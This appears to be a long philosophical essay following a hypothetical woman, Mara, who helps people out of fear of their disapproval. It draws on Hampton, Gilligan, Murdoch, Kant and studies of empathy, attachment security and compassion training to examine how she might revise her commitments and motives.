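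Utilitarians generally don't think that morality starts from equal rights, but they count each person's happiness equally, so they should also object to a rule that gives Mara's happiness no weight.

She can accept both arguments and still be generous. Mara was servile when she believed that her cousin was entitled to her money and that she would wrong him by keeping it. A woman who knows she is entitled to a free Saturday and spends it moving a friend's piano isn't servile. Someone who knows she may refuse but says yes out of fear isn't servile in this sense either, though her fear is a separate problem.

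Hampton (1993), in *Selflessness and the Loss of Self*, argues that some self-sacrifice isn't morally admirable. She describes an acquaintance, Terry, who was pregnant with twins while caring for two unruly boys, aged three and five. Terry's husband worked long hours and left most of the childcare and housework to her. By the end of the third month, Terry looked exhausted. One twin died in the fourth month, and the other was born at six months with many medical problems.

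Nobody can say whether rest would have changed this. When Hampton criticised Terry's husband, a friend defended him by saying that both she and Terry accepted that they should do most of the work at home. That seems a poor defence, because if Terry thought her own exhaustion was no reason to ask for help, her acceptance was part of the problem.

Hampton agrees with Kant that morality requires serving others even when it conflicts with a person's own interests. But she finds service commendable only if it is connected in the right way with the helper's will and self-conception. She also allows that people can love someone and still serve them reluctantly, because they have interests of their own. So a father who resents getting up at three in the morning for a crying baby can still deserve praise. It is harder to praise a parent who no longer has any plans of their own.

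To protect people from this, Hampton turns to the idea of a bargain. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Feminist Moral Psychology*, she thinks of morality as the terms people would agree on if each stood up for their own interests. She adds that everyone has intrinsic worth, because otherwise the bargainers could ignore anyone who had nothing to offer them. Mara can apply this test to the loans. If she and her cousin weren't afraid of each other, he would happily agree that she should lend and he should never repay, but she would not.

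In a footnote, Hampton suggests that philosophers have said so little about what people owe themselves because most of them have been men, who became aware that they were too self-regarding and wanted a morality that would correct this. In her account, they didn't realise that many people might need "a very different kind of correction". Her guess about their motives is hard to check. But advice that suits a selfish person can be bad for someone who can't refuse a request for a fourth loan.

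### Women who re-examined self-sacrifice

Mara may worry that if she starts counting her own interests, she will stop caring about anyone else's. The psychologist Carol Gilligan interviewed 29 women who were considering an abortion and had to decide how much their own interests counted (*In a Different Voice*, 1985). Pregnancy and abortion counselling services had referred the women to her. Twenty-one chose abortion, four decided to have the baby, one miscarried, and three were still in doubt.

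Some of the women equated goodness with self-sacrifice. Gilligan thought this was because they felt their survival depended on other people's acceptance. One, aged 25, had already had an abortion she didn't want. Her lover had made her feel that a baby would drive them apart, and she also felt responsible for his wife. Afterwards she was angry and blamed him. When she became pregnant by him again, she saw that the earlier decision had been her own and that she could have said no.

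Gilligan also quotes a student who wondered whether she was considerate only to win approval. "If I didn't get the right feedback, there might go all my values," the student said. Mara has the same worry about her own values.

Another woman, whom Gilligan (2015) calls Janet in *Revisiting "In a Different Voice"*, came to a different way of deciding. She was a 24-year-old Catholic nurse with a baby a few months old, an unemployed husband and a bad back. Her doctor had warned that another pregnancy so soon would leave her disabled. She also didn't feel ready to be tied down with two children, a reason she thought might be selfish.

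Janet believed that abortion meant taking a life, but she wanted an abortion, and she refused to hide either from herself. She called her decision good because it was honest and considered everyone involved, including herself. Gilligan concludes that selflessness is morally suspect because a selfless person can avoid responsibility for her choices, as Mara does when she says, "He asked me, so I had to."

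These interviews can't show how often people change in this way. Gilligan herself says that the women "weren't a sample" and that the study was exploratory. She also recalls asking them why, if it is good to respond to other people's needs, it should be selfish to respond to one's own. Woman after woman told her it was a good question. By asking it, Gilligan may have changed the opinions she was supposed to be recording.

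Gilligan arranged the women's thinking into three levels. At the first, they look after themselves; at the second, they equate goodness with self-sacrifice; and at the third, they care for both themselves and others. According to EBSCO's *Women's psychology according to Carol Gilligan*, no later study has validated these levels.

Gilligan's broader claim, that women tend to reason about morality differently from men, has also drawn heavy criticism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that Walker found no significant differences between the sexes at various stages of life. Greeno and Maccoby thought any differences had more to do with education or general cognitive development. Luria argued that Gilligan's sample could not support her conclusions, and Tronto argued that her claims perpetuate sexist stereotypes.

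Mara doesn't need the levels or the claim about women. She wanted to know whether someone could start considering her own interests and still consider other people's, and Janet did both.

So Mara drops her rule about requests and decides to consider each one, giving her own time and money the same weight as a friend's. She would advise a friend not to lend money to a man who had already failed to repay three loans. But if the friend complained about getting up early to drive a sick neighbour to hospital, Mara would still advise her to go.

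### When devotion is not a symptom

Once Mara has found one bad rule, she may start to find fault with everything she does for people. Every Sunday she visits a friend who has a long illness, and a colleague tells her that this is co-dependence. Piper discusses the idea in *The Problem of Moral Motivation*. Some psychotherapists use "co-dependent" for a person who sacrifices health, peace of mind or money to care for someone else, in order to feel powerful, in control or worth something. They think the carer wants the other person's good only as a means to these feelings.

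Piper accepts that self-protective motives explain some people's moral conduct in some circumstances, but objects to treating them as an explanation of everyone's. One complaint is that such explanations reduce people like Martin Luther King and Nelson Mandela to our worst motives. This is a weak argument by itself, since an insulting explanation can be true. Piper's better argument is that what looks like self-deception could equally well be a real capacity to act on principle without getting any satisfaction from it.

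Piper describes a woman who becomes a wife and mother although she doesn't want to. She is grateful to her parents, who would like grandchildren, and she has always seen herself in this role. She may also think she would be outstandingly good at it. From the outside she might look exactly like Hill's deferential wife, but Piper counts her as an altruist.

Both descriptions can be right, because the two women may believe different things. If Piper's woman knows she was free to disappoint her parents, Hill's argument gives no reason to call her servile, though one may still think she has made a mistake. If she thinks her own wishes never counted, she is much closer to the deferential wife.

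Mara can therefore ask whether she believes she is allowed to miss a Sunday visit, and whether she has specific evidence that she goes in order to feel in control. Her relief at the cancelled lift and the favours she did only when someone would know are evidence of fear. She has no evidence of a need for control apart from a colleague's theory, so she should keep visiting.

### What people need to hear

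Mara's remaining two commitments are "never say what will upset someone" and "help people in serious need". She doesn't quite follow the first, because she avoids saying upsetting things only when the person they would upset can hear her. She told the novelist that his book was almost ready, and then spent an hour telling her brother how bad it was.

Part of the rule has some merit. Pain is bad, and many true remarks do no good, such as telling someone that their haircut is a mistake when it will take two months to grow out. But the rule helps listeners only during the conversation. Because of it, the novelist was left with a false belief about his work, and the neighbour didn't tell her doctor about her chest pains.

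The psychotherapist Evelyn Sommers, in *Tyranny of Niceness*, calls one version of this "false altruism". Her examples include praising a dress one dislikes and, to spare his feelings, not telling a man that one wants to break up. She suggests asking people who do this whether they feared anything for themselves if they told the truth.

Sommers describes a client, Brad, who flew to Washington to spend a weekend with his lover, Jane, who was there on business. On the last day she left for an appointment, saying she would be back in two hours and they would then visit the Smithsonian. After three hours she rang to say she would be another half an hour, and an hour later she rang to say the same. When she arrived, it was too late for the visit. She apologised, and Brad forgave her.

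Later that week he told her that he needed the freedom to see other women. He never told her he was angry, and the relationship soon ended. Sommers suspects that Jane kept promising to be back soon because she didn't want to disappoint him either. If she had told him at noon that she wasn't coming, he could have gone to the museum. She could at least have decided whether to treat him better if he had told her he was angry.

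Sommers's cases are her own clients, who came to her because they were unhappy, so they are weak evidence about people whose tact has served them well. She also claims that niceness doesn't come in degrees, which can't be right, because someone can keep quiet about a haircut and speak up about chest pains.

Mara should narrow the commitment, then. She decides to avoid hurting people needlessly but to tell them what they need to know. One way to judge what they need is to ask whether knowing it would change what they do. The novelist needs her opinion because he is about to send his manuscript to agents and might revise it first. She can still tell him about any chapters she enjoyed.

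### People who cannot show displeasure

The commitment to help people in serious need has the best support of the four, but Mara has been applying it mostly to people who ask her or who might find out that she did nothing. Her fear starts when she sees that someone is displeased, and many of the people in greatest need will never show her displeasure, because some live on another continent and others are too ill or too shy to ask.

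Animals can't reproach Mara either, so her fear of reproach gives her no reason to help them. It can even stop her from helping. A dog two doors away spends frosty nights chained up in the yard, and she has said nothing because its owner would take offence.

Her spending shows the same pattern. Last year she lent £900, in three loans of £300, to her cousin, a man who sulks. She put £120 into envelopes for leaving presents and doorstep collections, and sent £40 to strangers, half for flood victims and half for a wheelchair. The total of £1,060 is a respectable 4% of her £26,500 take-home pay, but about 85% of it went to her cousin.

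Feeling more compassion may not be enough for her, because people empathise more readily with those who are close or similar to them, and with a single victim who has a name and a photograph. Their concern also doesn't grow in proportion to the number of people suffering. Some philosophers and psychologists therefore recommend relying less on empathy and more on reasoning.

Law, Syropoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning and empathy are not competing but complementary features of altruism*, tested whether people have to choose between reasoning and empathy. They studied 119 effective altruists, members of a movement that uses evidence to work out where help will do the most good. They also studied 65 people who had donated a kidney to a stranger, eight of whom had also donated part of their liver or bone marrow. The controls were 176 people from the general population.

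| | Effective altruists | Organ donors | Controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average share of income given to charity | 15.6% | 10.5% | 3.7% |
| Empathic concern | About the same as controls | Higher than both other groups | |
| Puzzles with a tempting wrong answer | Better than controls | Worse than controls | |
| Harder reasoning problems | Better than controls | Better than controls | |

Both groups of altruists also volunteered more than twice as much as the controls. When Law and colleagues asked people to divide money between more and less effective charities, both groups chose the effective ones more often than the controls did. The effective altruists had no more empathic concern than anyone else, and they were worse than the controls at identifying emotions in written statements. So people with rather different strengths helped others far beyond their own circle.

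Law and colleagues then tested within each group whether empathy predicted helping among people who reasoned equally well, and whether reasoning predicted it among people with equal empathy. Both predicted giving to effective charities among the effective altruists and the donors. In all three groups, people with more empathy had more impartial attitudes towards those close to them and those far away. Among the controls, they also gave more of their income to charity. These results are some evidence against the view that empathy mainly limits people's help to those close to them.

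Reasoning was less consistently linked to generosity. Effective altruists who scored higher on it reported giving a smaller share of their income and volunteering less, and controls who scored higher also gave less. Law and colleagues suggest that good reasoners may think more about what else they could do with the money, and that reasoning may have more effect on where people give than on how much. Among the controls, better reasoners cared more about effectiveness only if they also had a lot of empathy.

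None of this shows that empathy or reasoning caused anyone to give. Participants reported their own giving, and Law and colleagues recruited the effective altruists through the movement's own channels. They had hoped for 319 people in each group, but only 206 effective altruists finished the survey, and they excluded 87 of those for failing attention checks or sharing an internet address. Their description of the combined reasoning score also lists the empathic concern scale as one of its parts. This is presumably a mistake, but if it isn't, the empathy and reasoning scores overlap and comparing them is less informative.

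The results suggest that Mara shouldn't rely on feeling or calculation alone. If she waits to feel something for people she has never met, she may wait a long time, and if she only calculates, she may keep finding reasons to give less. She could decide how much to give before comparing charities, then choose by how great the need is and how much good the money will do.

She can't do this for everyone in need. Hampton points out that morality can't require people to be friends with everybody, though she thinks it does require some sense of connection with all other people. Mara decides to keep the commitment and extend it to those who can't ask, including animals. She will set aside a fixed sum each year for people she will never meet. If she sends them the £300 her cousin wants, they will get £340 instead of £40, and she will be no better off than if she had lent it to him.

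### Revisions that happen to be convenient

| What Mara had been following | What she decides to follow | What changes for her |
|---|---|---|
| Keep promises to people who will bring them up | Keep promises to everyone, and don't make one just to end a conversation | She owes the teacher a visit |
| Agree to whatever anyone asks, if they would mind a refusal | Consider each request, and count her own time and money as she would a friend's | She can refuse the fourth loan |
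| Never say what will upset someone who can hear | Don't hurt people for no good purpose, but tell them what they need to know | She has to talk to the novelist and the dog's owner |
| Help people in serious need who ask, or who might find out | Help people and animals in serious need, including those who can't ask, and set money aside for strangers | She gives more to people who will never thank her |

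Only one of these changes makes Mara's life easier. If all four had, she would have reason to wonder whether she had discovered something about ethics or was just tired of helping people. Someone who has spent years on other people's errands will be glad to learn that she did them out of fear, if it means she can stop, so she is less likely to check that conclusion for mistakes.

Gilligan describes women who went too far in this way. They saw that they had been protecting others at their own expense, and they gave up moral obligation altogether instead of extending their concern to include themselves. Gilligan thinks this happens when a woman is too unsure of her own worth to claim equality, and so sees no choice except to sacrifice herself or to look after nobody else. Hill's argument offers another choice, since it gives Mara standing equal to her cousin's but no greater.

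Mara should examine refusals most carefully because refusing is the change that suits her. For each one, she can ask who would lose by it and whether she could put it right if she was wrong. If she refuses her cousin a loan and then learns that he is about to lose his flat, she can still lend him the money. But if she refuses to drive her neighbour, the neighbour may miss a scan after waiting months for it. Mara can therefore try refusing loans long before she tries refusing lifts.

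Mara should also check whether she has corrected an inconsistency in the cheapest way. She had put her cousin ahead of his needier sister only because of his sulking. She could be consistent by refusing them both, which would save her £300. But the sister's need is still a good reason to lend to her, and Mara could ring her before Monday to ask whether she would like the money.

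## Changing the motive without losing the good conduct

When Mara's cousin calls on Monday, she will know that she may refuse him but will still feel sick, because her dread hasn't changed with her principles. She can leave the dread alone, develop other motives alongside it, or try to get rid of it.

### What depends on the fear

Mara has some reason to leave her motive alone. The neighbour gets to her appointments, and she doesn't need Mara to feel anything in particular on the way there. Working on one's motives also takes time that one could spend on other people.

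But fear stops motivating help when there is an easier way out, such as the back stairs. It can also make the help worse, partly because it is hard to listen to someone while wondering how one is coming across. Mikulincer (2008), in *A Behavioral Systems Perspective on Compassionate Love*, reviews research on people high in attachment anxiety, who want a lot of closeness and approval and worry about not getting it. They tend to get too wrapped up in a partner's problems and to insist on helping when the partner doesn't want it. In one study, people talked with someone they believed had recently been diagnosed with cancer. The more anxious participants felt more uncomfortable and were more likely to report self-critical thoughts afterwards.

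Getting rid of the dread would make Mara's life more pleasant and make it easier for her to be honest with the novelist, but some of her good conduct depends on it. In the earlier example, it took her concern (3) and her fear (4) together to outweigh 5 units of trouble. If she reduced her fear to 1 and changed nothing else, the total would be 4, and she would stop driving the neighbour.

Mara can prevent this in two ways. If her concern rose to 6, she would still drive even with no fear. She could also make the favour less trouble. If booking the morning off as soon as the neighbour knows the date reduced the trouble of driving to 2 units, her existing concern would be enough.

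Motives don't really come in units, but the order of the changes matters for the same reason. Where people rely on her help, Mara should build up something else to support it before she works on the fear. Where she has decided she needn't do the favour, she can start on the fear at once.

### Learning to care by acting

In the *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says that people acquire virtues much as they acquire crafts, becoming builders by building and just by doing just acts. But he adds that people also become bad lyre players by playing the lyre. Mara has been helping people for most of her life, but the habit she has practised and mastered is noticing a displeased face, saying yes and feeling relieved.

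So Mara needs to practise something slightly different. For Aristotle, a person acts with full virtue only if she knows what she is doing, chooses the act for its own sake and has a settled character. Nobody can begin with a settled character, but Mara can ask the neighbour what the appointment is for before she says yes, so that she at least has the reason for going in mind when she agrees.

Aristotle also advises people to work out which way they lean and pull themselves in the opposite direction, as one straightens warped wood. Someone who has always said yes may need, for a while, to refuse more often than she eventually will. Aristotle describes such people as praising everything and objecting to nothing because they think they must never give pain to anyone they meet.

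Kant's advice is more surprising, since he denied that acts of sympathy have moral worth. In *The Metaphysics of Morals* (1797), he says we have an indirect duty to cultivate the sympathetic feelings nature gave us. He says people shouldn't avoid sickrooms, debtors' prisons or places where they will find the poor to spare themselves painful feelings, because such feelings can move them to do what the thought of duty alone might not. Kant also says that someone who helps others will come to love them as a result, so Mara needn't wait until she loves people before she starts helping them.

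He didn't want people to wallow, though. If a friend is in pain and I can't help, he says, letting myself catch the pain means that two people suffer instead of one. Mara should take this seriously, because an afternoon on a hospital ward could easily increase her distress but not her concern, which would only give her practice at panicking.

What she attends to when she gets there makes a difference. Iris Murdoch gives an example in *The Sovereignty of Good* (1970). A mother-in-law, M, always behaves perfectly towards her son's wife, D, but privately thinks her common and noisy. M suspects that she is being snobbish and jealous, so she looks again, and gradually comes to see D as spontaneous and refreshingly simple. M treats D no differently from before, but Murdoch insists that M has done something morally important.

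Murdoch thought people fail to see one another mainly because of fantasy, by which she meant the anxious mind's habit of making up stories about itself. Her remedy is attention, a term she took from Simone Weil for looking patiently and lovingly at a particular person or thing as it really is. She recalls brooding at a window over some damage to her prestige, then noticing a hovering kestrel. For a moment she was aware of nothing but the bird, and when she returned to the grievance it seemed less important.

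Mara imagines that her neighbour is about to get cross. She spends the drive checking for signs of it, so she doesn't notice that the neighbour has gone quiet because she is frightened of the scan. Paying attention to the neighbour is a safe place to start, because it wouldn't change anything she relies on Mara to do.

Murdoch offers examples but no evidence that attentive people help more. She also concedes that M may be deceiving herself about D. Mara can guard against this by asking whether she ever notices anything unwelcome when she looks harder. If she looks properly at her cousin, for instance, she may notice that he has a new car.

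### Ngo and Tomasik on their own motives

Richard Ngo and Brian Tomasik have written about working with their own self-protective motives. Their essays are personal accounts, and neither is evidence of what would happen to anyone else.

In *Replacing fear*, a series of twelve essays, Ngo writes that he thinks fear holds him back more than any other negative emotion, and he counts guilt as a kind of fear. His method is to work out what he is afraid of and then look for evidence that it won't happen, much as a therapist might treat a phobia of spiders by having the patient spend time near one. He thinks people who come to trust themselves this way can act from excitement much more often. He warns that he relies mostly on his own experience, and that some readers should do the exact opposite of what he recommends.

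The part about evidence suits Mara well, since she has very little idea what people do when she refuses them. Excitement is less promising, because few people feel excited about driving to a hospital at half past seven in the morning, and the neighbour would be no safer with a driver who came only when excited.

Tomasik (2017), who worries about the suffering of animals as small as beetles, sees more value in painful motives. He compares his own to those of a parent with a crying baby, who can't attend to anything else until the crying stops and isn't thrilled by the chance to comfort the baby. He says he helps partly to relieve his own pain, and that guilt stops him from relieving it by looking away. He isn't sure that without the pain he would choose altruism over the many other projects that excite him.

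He sees drawbacks too. Someone in that state wants to act immediately, so they pick worms off the pavement when slower work might spare far more worms. They also become less willing to hear that they might be wrong. But when he works for enjoyment, he drifts towards whatever is most interesting. So he lives mostly by enjoyment, and every few months he lets himself feel the horror of suffering and asks whether his work is still useful. He has never tested whether he could manage without the pain, because he fears doing permanent damage.

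This gives Mara no reason to keep dreading reactions like her cousin's sulks. Tomasik's pain is a response to the worm, which nobody would blame him for walking past, whereas her dread is a response to other people's displeasure. If she also feels distress like his, for example over the chained dog, she has some reason to keep that distress.

### When people feel safer

If Mara became less afraid, would she go on helping? The most relevant experiments come from attachment theory, which the psychiatrist John Bowlby developed to explain how children seek protection from their caregivers. Attachment security is the sense that others will be there when you need them. Mikulincer and others think people who lack it are too busy protecting themselves to attend to anyone else.

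*Attachment, caregiving, and altruism* (Mikulincer, Shaver and colleagues, 2005) reports five experiments, each run in both Israel and the United States. In the first two, as Mikulincer describes them, participants watched a woman, who was working with the experimenters, do increasingly unpleasant tasks. She became very upset when she had to stroke a large live tarantula. She refused to go on but offered to change places, and the participants had to decide whether to take over.

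Shortly before, the experimenters had reminded some participants of a person who made them feel secure, either by flashing the person's name on a screen too quickly to read or by asking them to think about the person. The others were reminded of an acquaintance, or of someone close who didn't make them feel secure. About 70% of those reminded of someone who made them feel secure took the woman's place, compared with about 30% of the rest.

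Two of the later experiments tested whether people helped in order to cheer themselves up. Participants read about a woman in serious personal and financial trouble. Some expected to watch a comedy film straight afterwards, which gave them another way to improve their mood. Others learned that the woman was chronically depressed and might not feel any better if they helped. These conditions made people less willing to help, but not if they had been given a reassuring reminder. So feeling safe seems to have made their willingness to help depend less on what they got out of it, which is what Mara would hope for.

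The evidence is weaker than it looks from these percentages. The five experiments came from one group of researchers, and psychologists have since failed to replicate several other findings about the effects of brief reminders. The preregistered replication *Does Your Love Lift Me Higher?*, with 281 participants, found that thinking about someone close made people feel more secure, but it didn't test helping.

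Gillath, Liese and Karantzas (2025), in *Can a One-Time Subtle Attachment Security Priming Impact Outcomes in the Real World?*, tested attachment security priming outside the laboratory. On an American campus, they put up either a Picasso drawing of a mother and baby or an abstract picture, then asked passers-by to fill in some questionnaires without pay. Their assistants counted 21,319 people walking past, some of them more than once, and 82 agreed. Of those, 44 had passed the mother and baby and 38 the abstract picture. The difference is so small that the result can be statistically significant only because fewer people walked past the mother and baby. This is very weak support. The data also date from 2010 and 2011, and filling in a questionnaire is very different from sitting with a sick friend.

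### When people practise compassion

Other researchers have tried to increase concern directly. *The Role of Compassion in Altruistic Helping and Punishment Behavior* describes compassion meditation, in which a person pictures someone and silently repeats phrases such as "May you be free from suffering". They may do this for a loved one, themselves, a stranger, and someone they find difficult.

In *Compassion Training Alters Altruism and Neural Responses to Suffering*, Weng, Fox and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned people to train in either compassion or reappraisal for half an hour a day over two weeks. The reappraisal group practised thinking differently about stressful events to feel less upset. Everyone then played an internet game, supposedly with strangers. Each participant saw a player with $10 give only $1 to someone who had nothing. The participant could then spend some of their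 own $5 to make that player give the other person twice the amount spent.

The people who had practised compassion spent $1.14 on average, compared with $0.62 for those who had practised reappraisal. The game was anonymous, so fear of disapproval is an unlikely explanation. But Weng and colleagues excluded 15 of the 56 people who finished because they didn't believe the other players were real, which left a sample of 41.

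The researchers also hadn't measured anyone's generosity before the training. Compassion practice may have made people more generous, or learning to calm themselves may have made the other group less generous. Mara has to worry about the second possibility if she sets out to remove her dread. The compassion group also spent more than a separate sample of people with no training, which gives some support to the first possibility, but those people weren't randomly assigned.

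Within the compassion group, people whose reported arousal at pictures of suffering fell the most tended to give more (a correlation of −0.45). There was no such link in the reappraisal group. This suggests that becoming less upset may lead people to give more only if they also care about those who are suffering.

The ReSource project in Germany was much larger and longer. In *Distinct mental trainings differentially affect altruistically motivated, norm motivated, and self-reported prosocial behaviour*, Böckler, Tusche and colleagues (2018) followed 332 adults, most of whom took one or more three-month courses. One course trained attention, one trained care and compassion, and one trained people to understand other points of view. Each began with a three-day retreat, followed by weekly classes and daily practice. Ninety people had no training. The researchers measured altruism by combining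 several tasks, including donations to real charities and a game in which players could give up something to help a stranger.

Only the compassion course detectably increased altruistic behaviour. The effect was 0.30 standard deviations compared with the untrained group, which would put the average person on the course ahead of about 62% of untrained people. That is a modest effect for three months of daily practice. Böckler and colleagues point out that small studies can easily overestimate an effect of this size, and the estimate from the two-week experiment was 0.65.

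The course on other points of view is also relevant to Mara. She is already expert at working out what people are thinking, and getting better at it would probably not make her more generous.

All three courses led people to describe themselves as kinder. But those whose self-descriptions improved were no more likely than the others to have become more altruistic in the tasks (the correlation was −0.02). Mara should remember this in three months, when she will want to know whether she has changed and will be inclined to rely on her own impression.

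*The limited prosocial effects of meditation* (Kreplin, Farias and Brazil, 2018) gives a reason for caution about all such training. It combined randomised trials of meditation in healthy adults and found increases in compassion and empathy, but no increase in connectedness and no reduction in aggression or prejudice. Compassion rose only in trials where the comparison group did nothing and one of the study's authors taught the meditation. The ReSource comparison group also did nothing. The project's other courses make it less likely, though still possible, that people became more generous merely because they had joined a project.

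### Whether caring more will hurt more

Mara may hesitate to cultivate concern because she expects it to feel like dread. For *Self-oriented affective empathy is associated with increased negative affect*, Hülsemann, Kaurin and colleagues (2025) asked 259 parents and 938 other adults about their empathy and mental health. In both samples, people more prone to personal distress reported more depression and anxiety. People more prone to empathic concern did not, once the researchers accounted for their distress.

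Kang, Mesquiti and colleagues (2025), in *Empathy and helping*, found something similar from moment to moment. They showed 77 people a recording of someone telling an emotional true story and asked them to respond with words of support. Listeners prone to personal distress felt more nervous and anxious, while those prone to empathic concern felt more positive, for example more connected to the speaker. Listeners prone to concern also tended to be more helpful, and their positive feelings statistically accounted for part of that link. So concern may be less unpleasant than Mara supposes, even when the story is sad.

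Neither study shows that swapping distress for concern would make anyone happier or more helpful. Hülsemann and colleagues measured people only once and didn't measure helping. They also note that questions about distress overlap with questions about anxiety, so some of the link may come from asking nearly the same thing twice. Kang and colleagues compared only 77 people, who already differed from one another.

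### The missing experiment

None of these researchers set out to recruit people like Mara, who help a great deal because they are afraid. The nearest evidence concerns attachment anxiety. Mikulincer describes a survey of young adults in Israel, the Netherlands and the United States in which more anxious people volunteered about as much as others, but for more self-interested reasons, such as wanting to fit in, to get thanks or to forget their own problems. A survey can't show whether they would have volunteered less without those reasons or gone on for the reasons other people have.

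In the tarantula experiments, anxious people reported more distress at the woman's suffering but no more compassion. According to the review *Epidemiology of compassion*, they were no more or less likely to help. The reassuring reminder seemed to work whatever a person's attachment style, which is the most hopeful finding for Mara. But it lasted only minutes, and unlike Mara, the anxious participants weren't already driving someone to hospital every month.

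Cassidy (2017), in *Influences on Care for Others*, reports that in one of two studies, feeling secure made people less anxious about giving care. This doesn't show whether someone who has helped out of anxiety for years would keep helping without it. To find out, researchers would need to recruit such people, reduce the anxiety in a randomly chosen half, and ask the people they had been helping, a year later, whether the help had continued. Until someone does this, Mara has good reason to arrange for her most important help to continue even if easing her anxiety makes her less inclined to give it.

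### How the change goes wrong

Withdrawing help abruptly does the most harm. Suppose Mara decides on Tuesday to stop doing favours out of fear, and texts the neighbour to say that she can't do Thursday. Even if she is entitled to stop giving lifts, the neighbour shouldn't have to find out by being let down. She could have given a month's notice and helped to find another driver.

She might keep up the lifts and still use her discovery as an excuse to break other commitments. A colleague covered her shift last month on the understanding that she would do the same for him. When her turn comes, she refuses and tells him that she is learning to put herself first. She is breaking their agreement, even though this sounds like the sort of refusal she ought to be practising. One sign of this failure is that her reasons for refusing are all about her childhood, and she has stopped asking what she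 agreed to or what the other person needs.

A more conscientious person is likely to get stuck checking her motives. Mara rings her sick friend and then spends the evening wondering whether she did it out of love. If she decides that she did, she feels better for an hour, but then she wonders whether she decided that just to feel better. She now relieves an unpleasant feeling by checking her motives, as she used to by saying yes. She can tell the checking has gone too far when she remembers more about her reasons for ringing than about her friend's news.

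She may also become suspicious of other people's motives. When her brother brings her soup while she has flu, she thinks he did it only to avoid feeling guilty. Her suspicion has gone too far if nothing he could have done would count as kind, which is the same sign she learned to look for in her own case. It also gives her an excuse not to change, because she can tell herself there is no point in trying if nobody else is any better.

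Bernard Williams discussed a subtler failing in *Utilitarianism and Moral Self-Indulgence* (1976). Utilitarians sometimes say that a person who refuses to do something terrible, even for the sake of a good result, only wants to keep his own hands clean. Williams asked what would make this charge fair. A morally self-indulgent person thinks about his own generosity, where a generous person would think about what somebody needs. Williams didn't think everyone who sticks to a principle is guilty of this, since they may be thinking about the people they would otherwise harm.

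Mara would be guilty of it if she stayed at home one Sunday because she wasn't sure she would be visiting her friend for the right reason. Her friend would spend the afternoon alone so that Mara could have a clean motive. She can check by imagining that the neighbour's nephew offers to do all the hospital runs. If she is disappointed because she had wanted to do them properly this time, she has been thinking about her own goodness. (She might also be disappointed because she would miss the neighbour, which is a different matter.)

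### Mara's next three months

In October, Mara plans the help she will give until the end of January, whatever she concludes about her motives. She begins with the help that people can't easily do without. She asks the neighbour for all her appointment dates, writes them on the kitchen calendar and books the mornings off. The neighbour no longer has to ask, and Mara will turn up even if she isn't frightened of her. She asks the nephew whether he could drive if she were ill. She also fixes a day to see the retired teacher, keeps up her Sunday visits, and sets up a monthly payment for the strangers she has decided to support.

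She practises refusing on things that matter much less, about once a week:

1. She picks a request that the other person can easily manage without, and that she could still agree to later.
2. She says that she will answer tomorrow. That evening she writes down how she expects the person to react to a refusal, and scores her dread out of ten.
3. She refuses politely, without inventing an excuse.
4. She writes down what the person did and how long the dread lasted.

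She will want to skip the third step. If she says she has a dentist's appointment and her colleague believes her, she learns only that excuses work. She needs to find out what happens when he knows she could have said yes.

Suppose a coworker wants to swap shifts with Mara because he prefers Fridays. She expects him to be cold to her for a week if she refuses, and scores her dread at 8. He says "no problem" and asks someone else, and by lunchtime her dread is down to 3. After ten weeks she will have about ten predictions to compare with what people did. Some people will sulk, which is useful too, because she will learn that she can get through an afternoon with someone cross with her. If she has panic attacks, or if anyone she might refuse is likely to hurt her, she should get help before trying this.

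Her cousin is too difficult for a beginner to practise on, but he will ring on Monday anyway. She can decide on her answer beforehand, and if she can't say it, she can tell him she will ring back on Tuesday.

To develop concern, she keeps to small things she can do while helping. On each drive, she tries to find out one thing about how the neighbour is doing. After each important favour, she follows up once, when nobody expects her to. She might also try compassion meditation, as long as she doesn't expect much from it.

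At the end of January she repeats the secrecy test for the previous two months, this time separating serious needs from small requests. The first row below divides her original results (nine of ten seen, four of ten secret) in the same way. The other rows show results she might get, assuming the same number of cases of each kind.

| | Serious need, seen | Serious need, secret | Small request, seen | Small request, secret |
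|---|---|---|---|---|
| October | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Progress | 4 of 4 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| Less fear, but no more concern | 2 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 2 of 6 | 2 of 5 |
| No change | 4 of 4 | 2 of 5 | 5 of 6 | 2 of 5 |

She should look at the serious needs first, because if she looked only at the gap between seen and secret cases, she would pick the wrong row. In the third row the gap is gone, since she helped in four of ten cases of each kind, but two people in serious need asked her for help and didn't get it. In the second row she still helped slightly more when someone would know (seven against six), but she kept up the help that matters, extended it to people who would never have found out, and refused more of the small requests.

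The numbers are too small to settle much. If nothing had changed and chance alone had divided the six serious needs she met in secret between the two test periods, four or more would have fallen in the later one about 26% of the time. Mara also knows the test is coming, so she knows her secret choices will be counted. She can reduce that problem by using her inbox and bank statements instead of her memory, and by repeating the test in the summer without fixing a date.

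If Mara's help with serious needs has dropped, she restores it that week and stops practising refusals until it is secure. If nothing has changed, she hasn't failed anyone, because putting the lifts in her calendar has kept them going, and she might see whether a therapist can do more about the dread than she could. She should also notice how she reacts the next time the neighbour cancels an appointment. In the autumn, it took her an hour to wonder how the neighbour would get to the hospital. If she now asks before she hangs up, that is a good sign, even if she is also relieved to have the morning free.
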